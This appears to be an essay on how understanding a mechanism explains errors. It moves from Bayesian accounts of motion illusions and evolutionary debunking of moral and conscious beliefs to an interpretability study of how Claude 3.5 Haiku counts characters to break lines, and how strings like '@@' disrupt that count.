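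These effects involve an ambiguity in what the eye can measure. If we watch a long straight edge through a small hole, we can see how fast it moves at right angles to itself, but we can't see whether it is also sliding along its own length. Many velocities therefore fit what we see, so the visual system has to combine measurements from several edges to find how the whole object moves.

Researchers had proposed different rules for how the visual system works out a shape's motion from the motions of its edges. One rule picks the only velocity that fits all the edges, which gives the correct horizontal motion for the rhombus. Another averages the motions at right angles to the edges, which gives a diagonal. Each rule matches what people see in only some conditions. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) object to explaining this by saying that the visual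 system switches between rules, because a complicated enough mixture of rules could fit any experiment.

They replaced the rules with two assumptions, that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an observer assigns before looking. In this model, the prior is highest for no movement and falls as speed increases. The visual system combines the prior with the measurements using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

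For movement along a single line, the result is simple. Let m be the measured speed, P the variance of the prior (how widely it spreads around zero) and N the variance of the noise. Then

estimated speed = m × P / (P + N)

Suppose that P is 1 and that the eye correctly measures a pattern's speed as 4. If N is 1, the estimate is 4 × 1/2, or 2, so the pattern seems to move at half its real speed. If N is 0.25, the estimate is 4 × 1/1.25, or 3.2, and if N is 0.01, it is 3.96. The same rule therefore gives a nearly accurate estimate when there is little noise and an illusion when there is a lot. In this model, halving the contrast has the same effect as quadrupling the noise variance, so it can lower the estimate from 3.2 to 2.

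The thin rhombus works the same way in two dimensions. Its edges are nearly parallel, so a wide range of velocities roughly fits both of them, and the slower ones point diagonally. When the contrast is low, the prior favoring slow motion is strong enough to shift the perceived velocity to one of these. The edges of a fat rhombus point in very different directions, so a much narrower range of velocities fits them and the prior has little effect.

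These estimates, which Weiss and colleagues call optimal, are more accurate than the raw measurements on average, but not in every case. Suppose that speeds in the world follow the prior, and let N be 1. An observer who trusted her measurements would have an average squared error of 1, while one who followed the rule would have an average of 0.5. For the rare pattern that moves at 4, however, the rule gives an average squared error of 4.25, compared with 1 for trusting the measurement. The illusion is an error produced by a rule that works better overall. The pupil who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger also got both right and wrong answers from one rule, but she would have done better with a different rule.

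### How well the model fits

Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of movement with a computer mouse. Each person saw 100 presentations. The reported direction shifted gradually from diagonal to horizontal as the rhombus became fatter, and the model's predictions followed the shift closely.

The researchers had chosen one number to fit these data, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior. The result mostly doesn't depend on that choice; if it did, it would be weak evidence. Making the number ten times larger or smaller left the overall pattern unchanged. No value makes the model more accurate for thin rhombuses than for fat ones, or for low contrast than for high contrast, so the model would have failed if people had made the opposite errors.

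The researchers also compared the model with the results of six earlier experiments, adjusting the number for each experiment but keeping it fixed across conditions within it. In one, people judged whether slanted lines were moving up or down. At low contrast they did much worse than chance, and the model made the same mistakes. Another experiment used pairs of overlaid striped patterns. For some pairs at low contrast, one observer saw the combined pattern move about 55 degrees away from its true direction, and the model also predicted a large error.

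The model was less accurate about the size of the simplest illusion, the apparent slowing of a faint pattern. How slow the pattern looks depends almost entirely on the ratio between its contrast and that of the pattern beside it, but the model wrongly predicts that absolute contrast matters as well. Another group largely fixed this by measuring how strong the contrast looked to each person and using those measurements in the model. An earlier study contradicted the model altogether by finding that faint patterns look faster than bold ones when more than eight stripes a second pass a given point, but the same researcher later failed to reproduce this result.

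The most serious gap is that Weiss and colleagues, as they say themselves, have no direct evidence for their prior or their model of the noise. A researcher who could choose the prior after seeing the errors could make almost any illusion look reasonable. Weiss and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from movements in the world. They also suggest checking whether people who greatly underestimate the speed of faint patterns make larger errors about direction, as they should if each person has a fixed ratio of noise to prior. Three years later, in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2005) still described the agreement between people and such models as qualitative, and proposed a refined model.

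In a commentary on the 2002 paper, Geisler noted that researchers usually treat such illusions as the faults of an imprecise mechanism, and concluded that human vision may be closer to optimal than they had believed. That conclusion depends on the untested prior. If slow movements are less common than the prior implies, the rule could still describe what people see, but it would not be the best rule.

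The model largely answers the four questions. An experimenter knows how the pattern really moves, and the model shows how noise and a preference for slowness turn this into what people see. It specifies when the errors occur and, less exactly, how large they are. It also implies that raising the contrast should reduce the errors, which it does. If the visual system collects measurements over time, looking longer should reduce them too, and some experiments have found this effect. But the model describes a calculation without identifying the neurons that perform it, so it is not a mechanistic explanation in the strict sense. Weiss and colleagues mention one candidate, the cells in a motion-sensitive brain area called MT.

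### Are illusions the right errors to study?

The psychologist Heiko Hecht doubts that illusions reveal much about how vision works. The image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many three-dimensional scenes could have produced it. Hecht calls this the *underspecification problem*. People usually solve it well, and he thinks the errors that strike us as illusions are typically small ones we happen to notice, often because something in view contradicts them. The size of these errors therefore doesn't show how hard the problem is.

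Much larger errors go unnoticed. Hecht's example in *Manifest Illusions* is a task in which people draw the water's surface in a tilted beaker. Many draw it at an angle, as if they didn't know that water stays level, and experienced bartenders make the largest errors. Kohler, in *The Illusion of the Given and Its Role in Vision Research*, describes other experiments in which Hecht asked students about balancing beams and slippery surfaces. Even physics students did surprisingly badly.

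Hecht also argues that it is sometimes unclear whether there is an error at all. A lamp can look dim by day and blinding at night, and neither impression is obviously wrong. A film projector shows 24 still pictures a second with darkness in between, and the audience sees smooth movement. This is an illusion if we judge it by what is on the screen, but it is close to what happened in front of the camera. Here too, whether there is an error to explain depends on the standard of correctness.

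Kohler replies that scientists have studied this kind of *apparent motion* for more than a century, and that brain imaging has shown that largely the same areas process apparent and real movement. Researchers have also found activity in the earliest visual area of the cortex, at points corresponding to the path that a dot only seems to travel. In another display, pairs of dots flash alternately at opposite corners of a rectangle, and people can see them move either up and down or from side to side. Most favour up and down when they look at the centre. Seeing sideways movement requires the two halves of the brain to combine their signals, and Kohler and colleagues partly predicted the strength of a person's preference from the quality of the connections between the halves.

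Hecht grants that illusions have been important in the history of the field and that apparent motion is still fascinating. But he argues that people find it interesting mainly because they can notice that it is illusory, and that a mere difference between the world and what we see is too common to be called an illusion. This is partly a dispute about the word "illusion", which Kohler himself calls moot to some degree.

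The motion experiments support Kohler's view of what errors can teach. An error of 55 degrees is not small, and even a small error can be informative if rival theories make different predictions about it. If people had always seen the thin rhombus move horizontally, the rule that picks the one velocity fitting all the edges could have explained this, and researchers would have had no reason to suspect a preference for slow motion. But Hecht is right that this does little to solve the underspecification problem. The basic model of Weiss and colleagues covers only a single flat pattern sliding across the field of view, and Kohler accepts that research on illusions has yet to realize its potential for explaining how we see in depth.

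## Do debunking explanations give understanding, and of what?

The psychologists who studied the drifting rhombus had made the display themselves, so they knew that anyone who saw it move diagonally was wrong. We have no such check on beliefs about morality, God or consciousness, and people who doubt these beliefs often try to debunk them by explaining where they came from. A correct explanation can help us understand why people hold a belief. But, as with the mirage in the desert, it doesn't settle whether the belief is true or, if it is false, what is true instead.

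### The premises of a debunking argument

Suppose you believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learn that you have caught a virus that makes people believe exactly that. Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, use this case to illustrate the general form of a debunking argument. With their first premise split in two, it runs as follows:

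1. A cause C explains why we believe that p.
2. C would have made us believe that p whether or not p was true.
3. If we learn that we would believe p whether or not it was true, we should give up the belief.
4. Therefore we should give up the belief that p.

Someone who leaves out the second premise commits the *genetic fallacy*, rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. "You only think so because your mother told you" is no objection if your mother is a reliable witness. Vavova, a critic of evolutionary arguments against morality, summarizes them in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* as the claim that we believe what we do because we evolved to, and are therefore not justified. That short form would also count against our belief that cliffs are dangerous. A debunker has to add that evolution would have given us the belief even if it were false, which is implausible for cliffs.

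Bayes' rule shows what a successful debunking argument does to a belief. Let B be the fact that somebody believes p. Then

P(p | B) / P(not p | B) = [P(p) / P(not p)] × [P(B | p) / P(B | not p)]

The last fraction is the probability that the person holds the belief if it is true, divided by the probability that she holds it if it is false. Suppose our other evidence gives p a probability of 20%. If she would believe p nine times out of ten when it is true and one time in ten when it is false, the fraction is 9 and the probability of p rises to about 69%. If a virus makes her believe p whether or not it is true, the fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. It would fall below 20% only if she were more likely to believe p when it was false than when it was true.

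Debunking therefore leaves us with whatever our other evidence supports. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, adds that debunking a belief can still help someone who has a separate argument against it, by removing people's reasons for resisting that argument.

### Evolution and moral beliefs

In 1977 the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked what we have to assume to explain a moral judgement. Someone sees children setting fire to a cat and thinks they are doing something wrong. Harman argued that the observer's upbringing and psychology explain this reaction, so we don't need to assume that burning the cat really is wrong. By contrast, when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed, the best explanation of the trail, and so of her conclusion, includes the proton.

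Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, added an evolutionary account of where our moral judgements came from. She argues against *realism*, the view that some things are good or right independently of all our attitudes. She compares two explanations of why people almost everywhere think they should look after their children. On the *tracking account*, our ancestors did better because they could recognize moral truths, including this one. On the *adaptive link account*, ancestors who thought this way took better care of their children and so left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true.

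Street prefers the adaptive link account because it assumes less and makes it clearer how making a judgement helped people to reproduce. She also argues that it explains more, including why people have made judgements that many now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. It can also explain why nobody makes certain judgements, such as that we have a reason to scream at purple things. A defender of the tracking account can only say that such a judgement is false, which doesn't explain why we don't make it.

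The adaptive link account also suggests what we would have valued if our history had been different. If humans had evolved more like lions, Street says, men might often have felt that they should kill children who were not their own. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might have valued our own survival only for its use to the community. Someone who can work this out understands something about why people have the values they do, provided the evolutionary story, which Street calls speculative, is right. She thinks natural selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and shaped our considered judgements only indirectly, alongside culture and reflection.

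A realist who accepts this story has to say how evolution relates to moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, forming moral beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One could object that people can also correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements, and evolution has influenced those too. If the realist says instead that evolution led us towards the truth, she has to defend the tracking account.

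Street concludes that realism is mistaken and that moral truths depend in some way on our attitudes, not that nothing is right or wrong. Korman calls an argument of this kind *conditional*, because it concerns only what a realist would have to accept. Street does say that if realism were true and evolution had no relation to the truth, most of our moral beliefs would probably be false. The debunking argument alone doesn't establish this, so she also relies on the enormous number of possible moral judgements, which makes it unlikely that evolution would have hit on the true ones by chance.

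Other philosophers have used evolution to discredit some moral beliefs and keep the rest. Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that this is incompatible with Street and Richard Joyce's sweeping argument. If their argument works, a realist can't use it against one moral theory and then rely on moral intuitions to support another.

### Three replies

The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman by asking what would have happened if the children had not been doing anything wrong. They would probably have been doing something harmless, such as racing their bikes, and the observer would not have thought it wrong. In that sense her belief does depend on the truth. Harman needs a different comparison, in which the children burn the cat and it isn't wrong. Many realists think this is impossible, just as 1 + 1 could not have been 3, and it is hard to say what anyone would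 believe if something impossible were true.

*Third-factor* replies accept that moral facts don't cause moral beliefs, but claim that some other fact explains both. For example, feeding children helps them survive. This explains why evolution led us to think we should feed them, and according to the realist it also explains why feeding them is good. If so, the match between the belief and the truth isn't a coincidence.

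The obvious objection is that the reply assumes that children's survival is good, which is another belief that evolution would have given us whether or not it was true. Defenders answer that everybody has to rely on some beliefs while checking others, just as we can't test our eyesight without looking at something. This seems a fair defence for someone who still trusts some of her moral beliefs, because she can use them to explain why the others are accurate. It doesn't help someone who has already suspended judgement on all of them.

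Another reply is that the argument overgeneralizes. Korman discusses this objection and cites several philosophers on it, including White in *You just believe that because*. Tomorrow's sunrise can't cause today's belief that the sun will rise, and the belief doesn't make the sun rise either. If we had to give up every belief that lacks this kind of explanatory connection to the fact believed, we would have to give up all beliefs about the future.

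A debunker can respond by relaxing the requirement to let us keep a belief if some further fact explains both the belief and its truth. For example, the laws of nature explain the past sunrises that led us to expect the next one, and they will explain the next one too. But the relaxed requirement also permits the third-factor reply about feeding children. Korman considers it among the most important open questions in this debate whether anyone can find a requirement that spares beliefs about the future and still excludes the beliefs debunkers mean to target.

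Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, suggests a different account of what goes wrong with a debunked belief, and he applies it to desires, emotions and concepts too. On this account, learning about a belief's origin gives us reason to think that there is no satisfying explanation of how it could be fitting. The account works well for the sunlight virus. Once we know about the virus, we can explain the belief, but we can no longer explain how it would have come to be accurate except by luck. The account is less helpful about morality, because realists and their critics disagree about whether the third-factor explanation is satisfying.

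### When has someone explained an intuition away?

Debunkers often rely on the intuition that a belief isn't knowledge if we would have held it even if it were false. The philosopher Ernest Sosa rejects this intuition and tries to explain why it seems right.

In an example of Sosa's, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of a tall building and believes it will soon be in the basement. Her belief is not *sensitive*, because she would still hold it if the bag snagged on the way down. But it is *safe*, because bags hardly ever snag and she could not easily have been wrong. Sosa thinks she knows where the bag will be, and concludes that knowledge requires safety and not sensitivity.

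Sosa thinks so many people believe that knowledge requires sensitivity because they confuse sensitivity with safety. Safety means that if someone believed a claim, it would be true. Sensitivity means that if the claim weren't true, she wouldn't believe it. Each statement is the *contrapositive* of the other, which we get by swapping the two halves and negating both. A statement and its contrapositive are often equivalent, but statements about what would happen are an exception. Suppose a tap would leak only if someone had left it loose. Then if it leaked, it would not be leaking while tightly closed. The contrapositive is that if the tap were leaking while tightly closed, it would not leak, which is absurd.

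Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, uses this example to work out what it takes to explain an intuition away. The psychological claim must be true and must predict the intuition. The explanation must also not rely on the truth of the intuition, since otherwise "people think so because they can see that it is true" would count as explaining it away.

Sosa's explanation meets these conditions fairly well. He gives little evidence that people confuse statements with their contrapositives, but Ichikawa finds it plausible that many do, even after some reflection. The confusion clearly predicts the intuition, and would produce it whether or not knowledge requires sensitivity. An opponent could object that the two statements really are equivalent, so people who treat them alike make no mistake, but she would then have to find something wrong with the tap example. Even if Sosa is right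 about the psychology, he still needs examples like the rubbish bag to show that the intuition is false.

Other attempts fail because the psychological claim is untrue. John Hawthorne wanted to explain why we sometimes deny that a person knows an "either-or" statement that, on his theory, she does know. He suggested that we deny knowledge when the person knows the statement only by knowing one half of it, because she couldn't use it to infer the other half. Ichikawa replies that anyone who knows that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii obviously knows that he was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island. Hawthorne could limit his claim to the cases in which we do deny knowledge, but he would then have to show that we are wrong in those cases, which his opponents dispute.

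Ichikawa thinks that Tamara Horowitz did better with the intuition that it is worse to kill one person than to let five die. She used experiments on gambling in which most people, given $300, would rather take a further $100 than toss a coin for $200 or nothing. Given $500, most would rather toss a coin to lose either $200 or nothing than lose $100 for certain. Both choices are between $400 for certain and an even chance of $300 or $500, so people apparently give more weight to what looks like a loss. Horowitz proposed that we treat killing someone who was safe as a loss, and failing to save the five as a missed gain.

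The gambling results support the general tendency without assuming anything about the ethics of killing. They don't show that the same tendency produces the moral intuition, and a critic could deny that it does. Ichikawa also doesn't think that meeting his conditions is always enough to explain a belief away. For example, someone who has seen many green emeralds concludes that all emeralds are green, and would have concluded this even if a few unseen ones were blue. We don't want to say that pointing this out explains her conclusion away.

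### Rejecting what we cannot explain

Mayes describes a way to argue against a supposed fact. We ask what would have to be true of the world to explain it, and if the answer is absurd, we reject the supposed fact. He calls this an *explanatory reductio ad absurdum*. For example, if he received a letter with a cheque and a message that he had won ten million dollars, he wouldn't bother to open it, partly because he can't think why anyone would give him the money. In an ordinary reductio, we instead assume a claim and show that something absurd follows from it.

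He finds another example in the film *A Beautiful Mind*, in which the mathematician John Nash notices that a girl he has seen for years never gets older and concludes that she isn't real. Nash has a good reason to think she is an illusion, but he hasn't explained why he sees her. An explanatory reductio thus has the opposite gap from a debunking explanation, which explains why someone holds a belief without settling whether it is true.

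The danger is that our picture of the world may be wrong. Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out. Many scientists scorned the idea at first, especially biologists who thought evolution had to be gradual. According to Mayes's reconstruction of their reasoning, they took the need for such a catastrophe as a sign that the extinction had not been sudden and only looked that way because of gaps in the fossil record.

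Gaps in the rocks can make a slow extinction look abrupt. But fossils are rare, so the last known fossil of a species usually dates from before the species died out, and this can make an abrupt extinction look slow. To explain the suddenness away, the gradualists needed evidence that the record made this extinction look more abrupt than it was. Their dislike of catastrophes was not evidence of that. Most scientists now accept that the asteroid struck and played a major part in the extinction.

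People can also go wrong by accepting something because they can't think how else to explain the evidence. Mayes mentions a positive result from a reliable test for a very rare condition. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the condition and the test is right 99% of the time. Out of a million people, 100 have the condition and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 of the people who don't have it. The other explanation, a false positive, is therefore about a hundred times as likely, and someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the condition.

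### When do people treat an explanation as debunking?

Newspapers sometimes report brain research on religion as if it threatened belief in God. Plunkett and colleagues ran five online experiments in the United States to find out whether people think that explaining a belief by brain activity debunks it. In the first, participants read about Michael, whose brain scan showed activity in a certain region when he expressed a belief. The belief was scientific, religious or moral, for example that germs cause some diseases or that there is a God. Participants rated how his confidence should change, from −3 to +3. One group read that activity in this region usually goes with true beliefs, another that it usually goes with false ones, and a third only that the region is active when people express beliefs on that subject.

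The second experiment compared normal with abnormal brain activity, and the third extended the comparison to genes, ways of thinking and childhood development. The fourth, which dealt only with belief in God, separated two meanings of "normal" by varying whether the brain activity was common or rare, and whether the brain system was working as it evolved to or was defective.

| Experiment | Participants | What was said to lie behind the belief | Mean rating |
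|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Activity that usually goes with true beliefs | +1.36 |
| | | Activity that goes with beliefs on the subject | +0.83 |
| | | Activity that usually goes with false beliefs | −0.40 |
| 2 | 107 | Normal activity | +0.75 |
| | | Abnormal activity | −0.06 (no reliable change) |
| 3 | 258 | A normal process | +0.34 |
| | | An abnormal process | −0.17 (no reliable change) |
| 4 | 196 | A system doing what it evolved to do | +0.39 |
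| | | A defective system | −0.45 |

Participants thought that Michael should become more confident when the scientific explanation involved normal functioning, so they did not treat all scientific explanations as debunking. Abnormal functioning removed this boost in the second and third experiments, and clearly lowered confidence only in the fourth. Whether the activity was common or rare made no difference in that experiment, so participants' judgments depended on whether the system was working properly.

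The result for normal activity in the second experiment is odd, because participants had read that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. By Bayes' rule, Michael's confidence should have stayed the same. Plunkett and colleagues conclude that people use proper functioning as a sign that a process leads to the truth. This sign is unreliable, because in the model of motion illusions, a visual system that works as well as possible still makes people misjudge faint patterns. Street's argument also concerns tendencies that do exactly what they evolved to do, but she treats this as a reason for suspicion, whereas the participants found it reassuring. However, the experiments did not test evolutionary explanations like hers or explanations by wishful thinking.

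In the fifth experiment, 539 people read about a supposed discovery that explained either belief in God or atheism. They answered seven questions about it, such as whether they would accept it and whether schools should teach it. Atheists were more sceptical of an explanation of atheism if it involved abnormal rather than normal brain activity, and the reverse was true for an explanation of belief in God. Believers showed no reliable difference in either case. The evidence that people resist explanations that threaten their own beliefs therefore comes mainly from the atheists.

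The researchers excluded many participants, including about half of those in the third and fourth experiments, mostly for misunderstanding or misreading the material. They found the same main effects when they included everyone who finished. A more important limitation is that the stories linked beliefs to brain activity and other processes but did not describe these processes as causing the beliefs. The results show how people respond to hints about a belief's origin, and people might respond differently to a full causal explanation.

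### Is consciousness an illusion?

Hardly anyone doubts that there is something it is like to taste coffee or feel pain. Philosophers call this *phenomenal consciousness*. *Illusionists*, including Keith Frankish, hold that it doesn't exist. They accept that people taste, feel and react, but think that when we look inward, we misrepresent processes in our brains as having special qualities. They therefore have to explain why we judge ourselves to be phenomenally conscious.

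A closely related task is to explain why we think that consciousness is so hard to explain. David Chalmers, who believes that phenomenal consciousness is real, calls this the *meta-problem* of consciousness. He thinks that neuroscientists could in principle solve it, because what people say and judge depends on how their brains work. If they succeed with an explanation that never mentions phenomenal consciousness, illusionists can offer a debunking argument that these brain processes would have led us to judge that we are conscious whether or not we were, so the judgement gives us no reason to believe that we are.

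One reply resembles the third-factor reply about morality. If the processes that produce the judgement also give rise to consciousness, it is no coincidence that the judgement is true. Like the reply about morality, this one assumes part of what its opponent, here the illusionist, denies.

Chalmers has also argued that our judgements about consciousness don't get their support from their causes. He imagines a *zombie*, a being physically identical to one of us but with no experiences. A zombie would say that it was conscious, for the same physical reasons as we do, and it would be wrong. Chalmers holds that we have evidence the zombie lacks, namely the experiences themselves. An illusionist will answer that a zombie would claim to have that evidence too, with equal confidence. Chalmers and the illusionist disagree about whether we are aware of our experiences in a way that goes beyond any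 judgement our brains produce.

Consciousness is also a harder case than the moon. The moon can seem larger without being larger, but many philosophers think that if someone seems to herself to be in pain, she is in pain, because the seeming is already an experience. Illusionists therefore have to define "seeming" without mentioning experience, for example as a tendency to make certain judgements.

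There is no established explanation of these judgements yet, so illusionists can't cite known results to meet Ichikawa's requirement that the psychological claim be true. If scientists find an explanation, Chalmers and Frankish could both accept all of it. They would then both understand why people say they are conscious, but could still disagree about whether those people are right.

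## Can knowing how a model gets a task right reveal where it will go wrong?

Researchers can trace much of what happens inside a language model, which they cannot yet do for the brain processes that lead people to say they are conscious. They can also pick a task whose right answers nobody disputes. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, usually ends lines of text in the right place. They then used what they had learned to make it fail.

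Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a maximum line width. Someone typing such a text can see when a line is nearly full. A model receives only a sequence of numbers, one for each token, which don't include the token's length in characters or the line width. The model has to infer both before it can predict a *newline*, the token that ends a line.

The study's main example is a passage about engineers choosing a chemical element, with lines limited to 50 characters. The unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, so 8 remain. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up 9 characters with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the element were tin, the word would fit.

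### How Haiku breaks a line

Haiku's representation of each token includes the token's length. In the first two layers, attention heads combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. A head takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights, which add up to 1, are its *attention*. Each counting head puts all its attention on the last newline at the start of a line, then shifts it to more recent tokens as the line gets longer. The attention left on the newline therefore roughly measures the line's length so far.

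One head attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which its output represents a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once its attention has left the newline completely, its output represents about 40 characters, because the line then has about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The head lowers this estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at other distances, so together they give a finer estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the true count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

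Haiku stores the count as a position on a curve rather than as a single quantity that grows along the line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the network's activity for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie on a twisting curve, which looks like a helix when plotted in three dimensions. Six dimensions of the residual stream capture 95% of the variation along it. Because the curve bends, neighbouring counts stay distinguishable without very large values, and the network can rotate the counts, which the next step requires.

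To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers ablated it, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline. They also replaced the activity for a count of 42 with the average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model ended the line. These results are better evidence than the R² values, because a quantity can be readable from a network's activity without affecting the output.

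The newline token at the end of a line carries a similar representation of that line's width. Other attention heads, called *boundary heads*, compare this width with the current count. A head attends to a token when a direction computed at the current position lines up with one computed at that token. Before the comparison, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. A boundary head rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a width a few characters larger. It therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width is. The output of one boundary head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

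Later layers set the remaining space against the length of the most likely next word. In outline,

characters remaining = line width − character count

and the model predicts a newline if the next word needs more characters than that. The model represents the two lengths in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases that need a newline from those that don't. On real text, a classifier using such a boundary scored a place where the line should end above a place where it shouldn't in 91% of random pairs. Some of the failures come from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word.

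Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how Haiku turns the widths of several earlier lines into one limit. It might use the longest line, for example, or give more weight to recent ones. They also did not cover how it handles words made of several tokens or uncertainty in its own count.

### An error made from the mechanism

The researchers then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". *Diffs*, which list the changes between two versions of a file, use this string to mark off line numbers. In a diff, it can make sense to start counting a line somewhere other than at the newline.

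The researchers chose "@@" because it makes no sense in ordinary prose, and inserted it into the passage about aluminum without changing the line length. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the next newline reliably. Before the insertion, it had given that newline a probability of 0.79.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have this effect, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 two-character strings at the same two positions, half of them made of one character repeated. Most strings changed the probability of a newline moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeated characters were no more disruptive than mixed ones. Only a few strings disrupted the prediction substantially: "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of these look like pieces of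 code or separators.

The strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the newline probability more. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the distraction causes the error. A string such as "}}" might also change the probability because it suggests code, where lines end for other reasons. A stronger test would leave "@@" in the text, force the heads to attend to the newline as before, and see whether the newline prediction recovers.

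The error also appears when Haiku compares the lengths of two pieces of text. Inserting "@@" in one of them can make the model choose it as the shorter, regardless of the order of the options. But if the text after the "@@" is longer than the other option, the model picks the other option as shorter. It apparently judges the marked text's length by what comes after the "@@". If a line has 40 characters, 13 of them after the "@@", Haiku should wrongly call it shorter than a line of 30 characters but correctly call it longer than a line of 10.

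### What the mechanism predicted

The string "@@" plays no part in the mechanism for ordinary prose. The researchers found it by searching other text for unusual behaviour in attention heads. Because they understood the mechanism, they already knew which heads were important, and this made the search much smaller. They then predicted that "@@" would distract the same heads in prose and disrupt the line breaks, and it did.

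They found the other six strings by testing 180. Someone who knew nothing about Haiku's attention heads could have done the same, or even tested every pair of characters on an English keyboard, since there are fewer than 10,000. That person would have had a list of harmful strings but no reason to expect trouble when the model compares two lengths directly. The mechanism connects these failures, because both tasks require the model to measure a stretch of text.

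The direction of the error is harder to predict from the mechanism. In the counting head described above, less attention on the newline normally goes with a longer line. But attention to "@@" could make a line seem longer or shorter, depending on what the head passes on from "@@", and we can't learn that from lines without it. The attention patterns that Gurnee and colleagues show are also from newline tokens, where the model measures a line that has already ended. A mistake there would change the model's estimate of the limit, while a mistake in the current line would change its count, and either could disrupt the newline prediction. Inserting "@@" in one line at a time would help to separate the two effects.

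The evidence therefore answers some of the four questions about an explained error better than others. The researchers knew the true line limit because they had set it at 50 characters, but Haiku had to infer it from the passage. The two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters, and the first had no room for the word "the", so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. If it were 51 or 52, "aluminum" would fit, so some of the probability that Haiku originally gave to other tokens may reflect reasonable doubt rather than error. When "@@" is present, the distracted heads plausibly explain how the error arises, though the decisive test is missing. The direct comparisons provide the best evidence of when the error occurs and how large it is. Deleting "@@" removes the error, but this requires no more understanding than removing the moon illusion by looking through a paper tube.

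Gurnee and colleagues call the effect a "visual illusion" and compare it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change how long a line looks. They find the parallels with human vision suggestive but are "not claiming any direct analogy". One possible interpretation, they write, is that the model misapplies something it learned about diffs, much as people apply expectations about perspective to flat drawings. If so, the same habit gives right results in diffs and wrong ones in prose, like the pupil's rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger. A model trained without diffs should then be much less susceptible to "@@", unless it had learned to treat the string as a separator from some other kind of text.

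### Looking for the same curve in other models

Anthropic does not publish Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't inspect its attention heads. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for similar mechanisms in models with public weights, using a thousand documents wrapped at 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where one was due, and fitted a linear formula to each layer's activity to see how well it could recover the character count.

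| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² for the count | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (range for Gemma-3 models) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range for GPT-2 models) | 0.363 | 6 |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain the differences. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matter more, particularly the amount of formatted text. The count is slightly easier to recover from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicts far fewer newlines, so the count alone doesn't explain the differences either. A model that can count may still fail at a later step, such as comparing the count with the width.

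In most of these models, the average activity for each count again follows a smooth curve. But three dimensions capture at least 93.9% of the variation in every model except GPT-2, while capturing a similar share in Haiku took six dimensions. The count is also easiest to recover in later layers, and the best layer is never one of the first two, whereas the same kind of formula reached 0.985 after an early layer of Haiku.

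Part of this disagreement may come from the line widths used. Gurnee and colleagues used widths from 15 to 150 characters, but Sinii and Balagansky used only 150. With a single width, the characters counted and the characters remaining always add up to 150, so a formula that recovers one also recovers the other. Some of the later peaks could therefore reflect the distance to the end of the line, which Haiku computes after the count.

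In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) asked whether the same geometry appears when models track other quantities. In two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, a single dimension captured most of the variation for table columns and for the depth of nested brackets. Indentation in code needed two or three dimensions, and the size of written numbers needed four or five, with no clear order among them. The bracket result is weaker evidence of counting than it may seem, because in the smaller Gemma model the main contrast was between being outside all brackets and being inside some, and depths from 2 to 10 looked nearly identical. The models also differed in how strongly their attention heads twisted the representations. For indentation, Qwen's highest twist score was 0.80, against 0.21 and 0.33 for the Gemma models.

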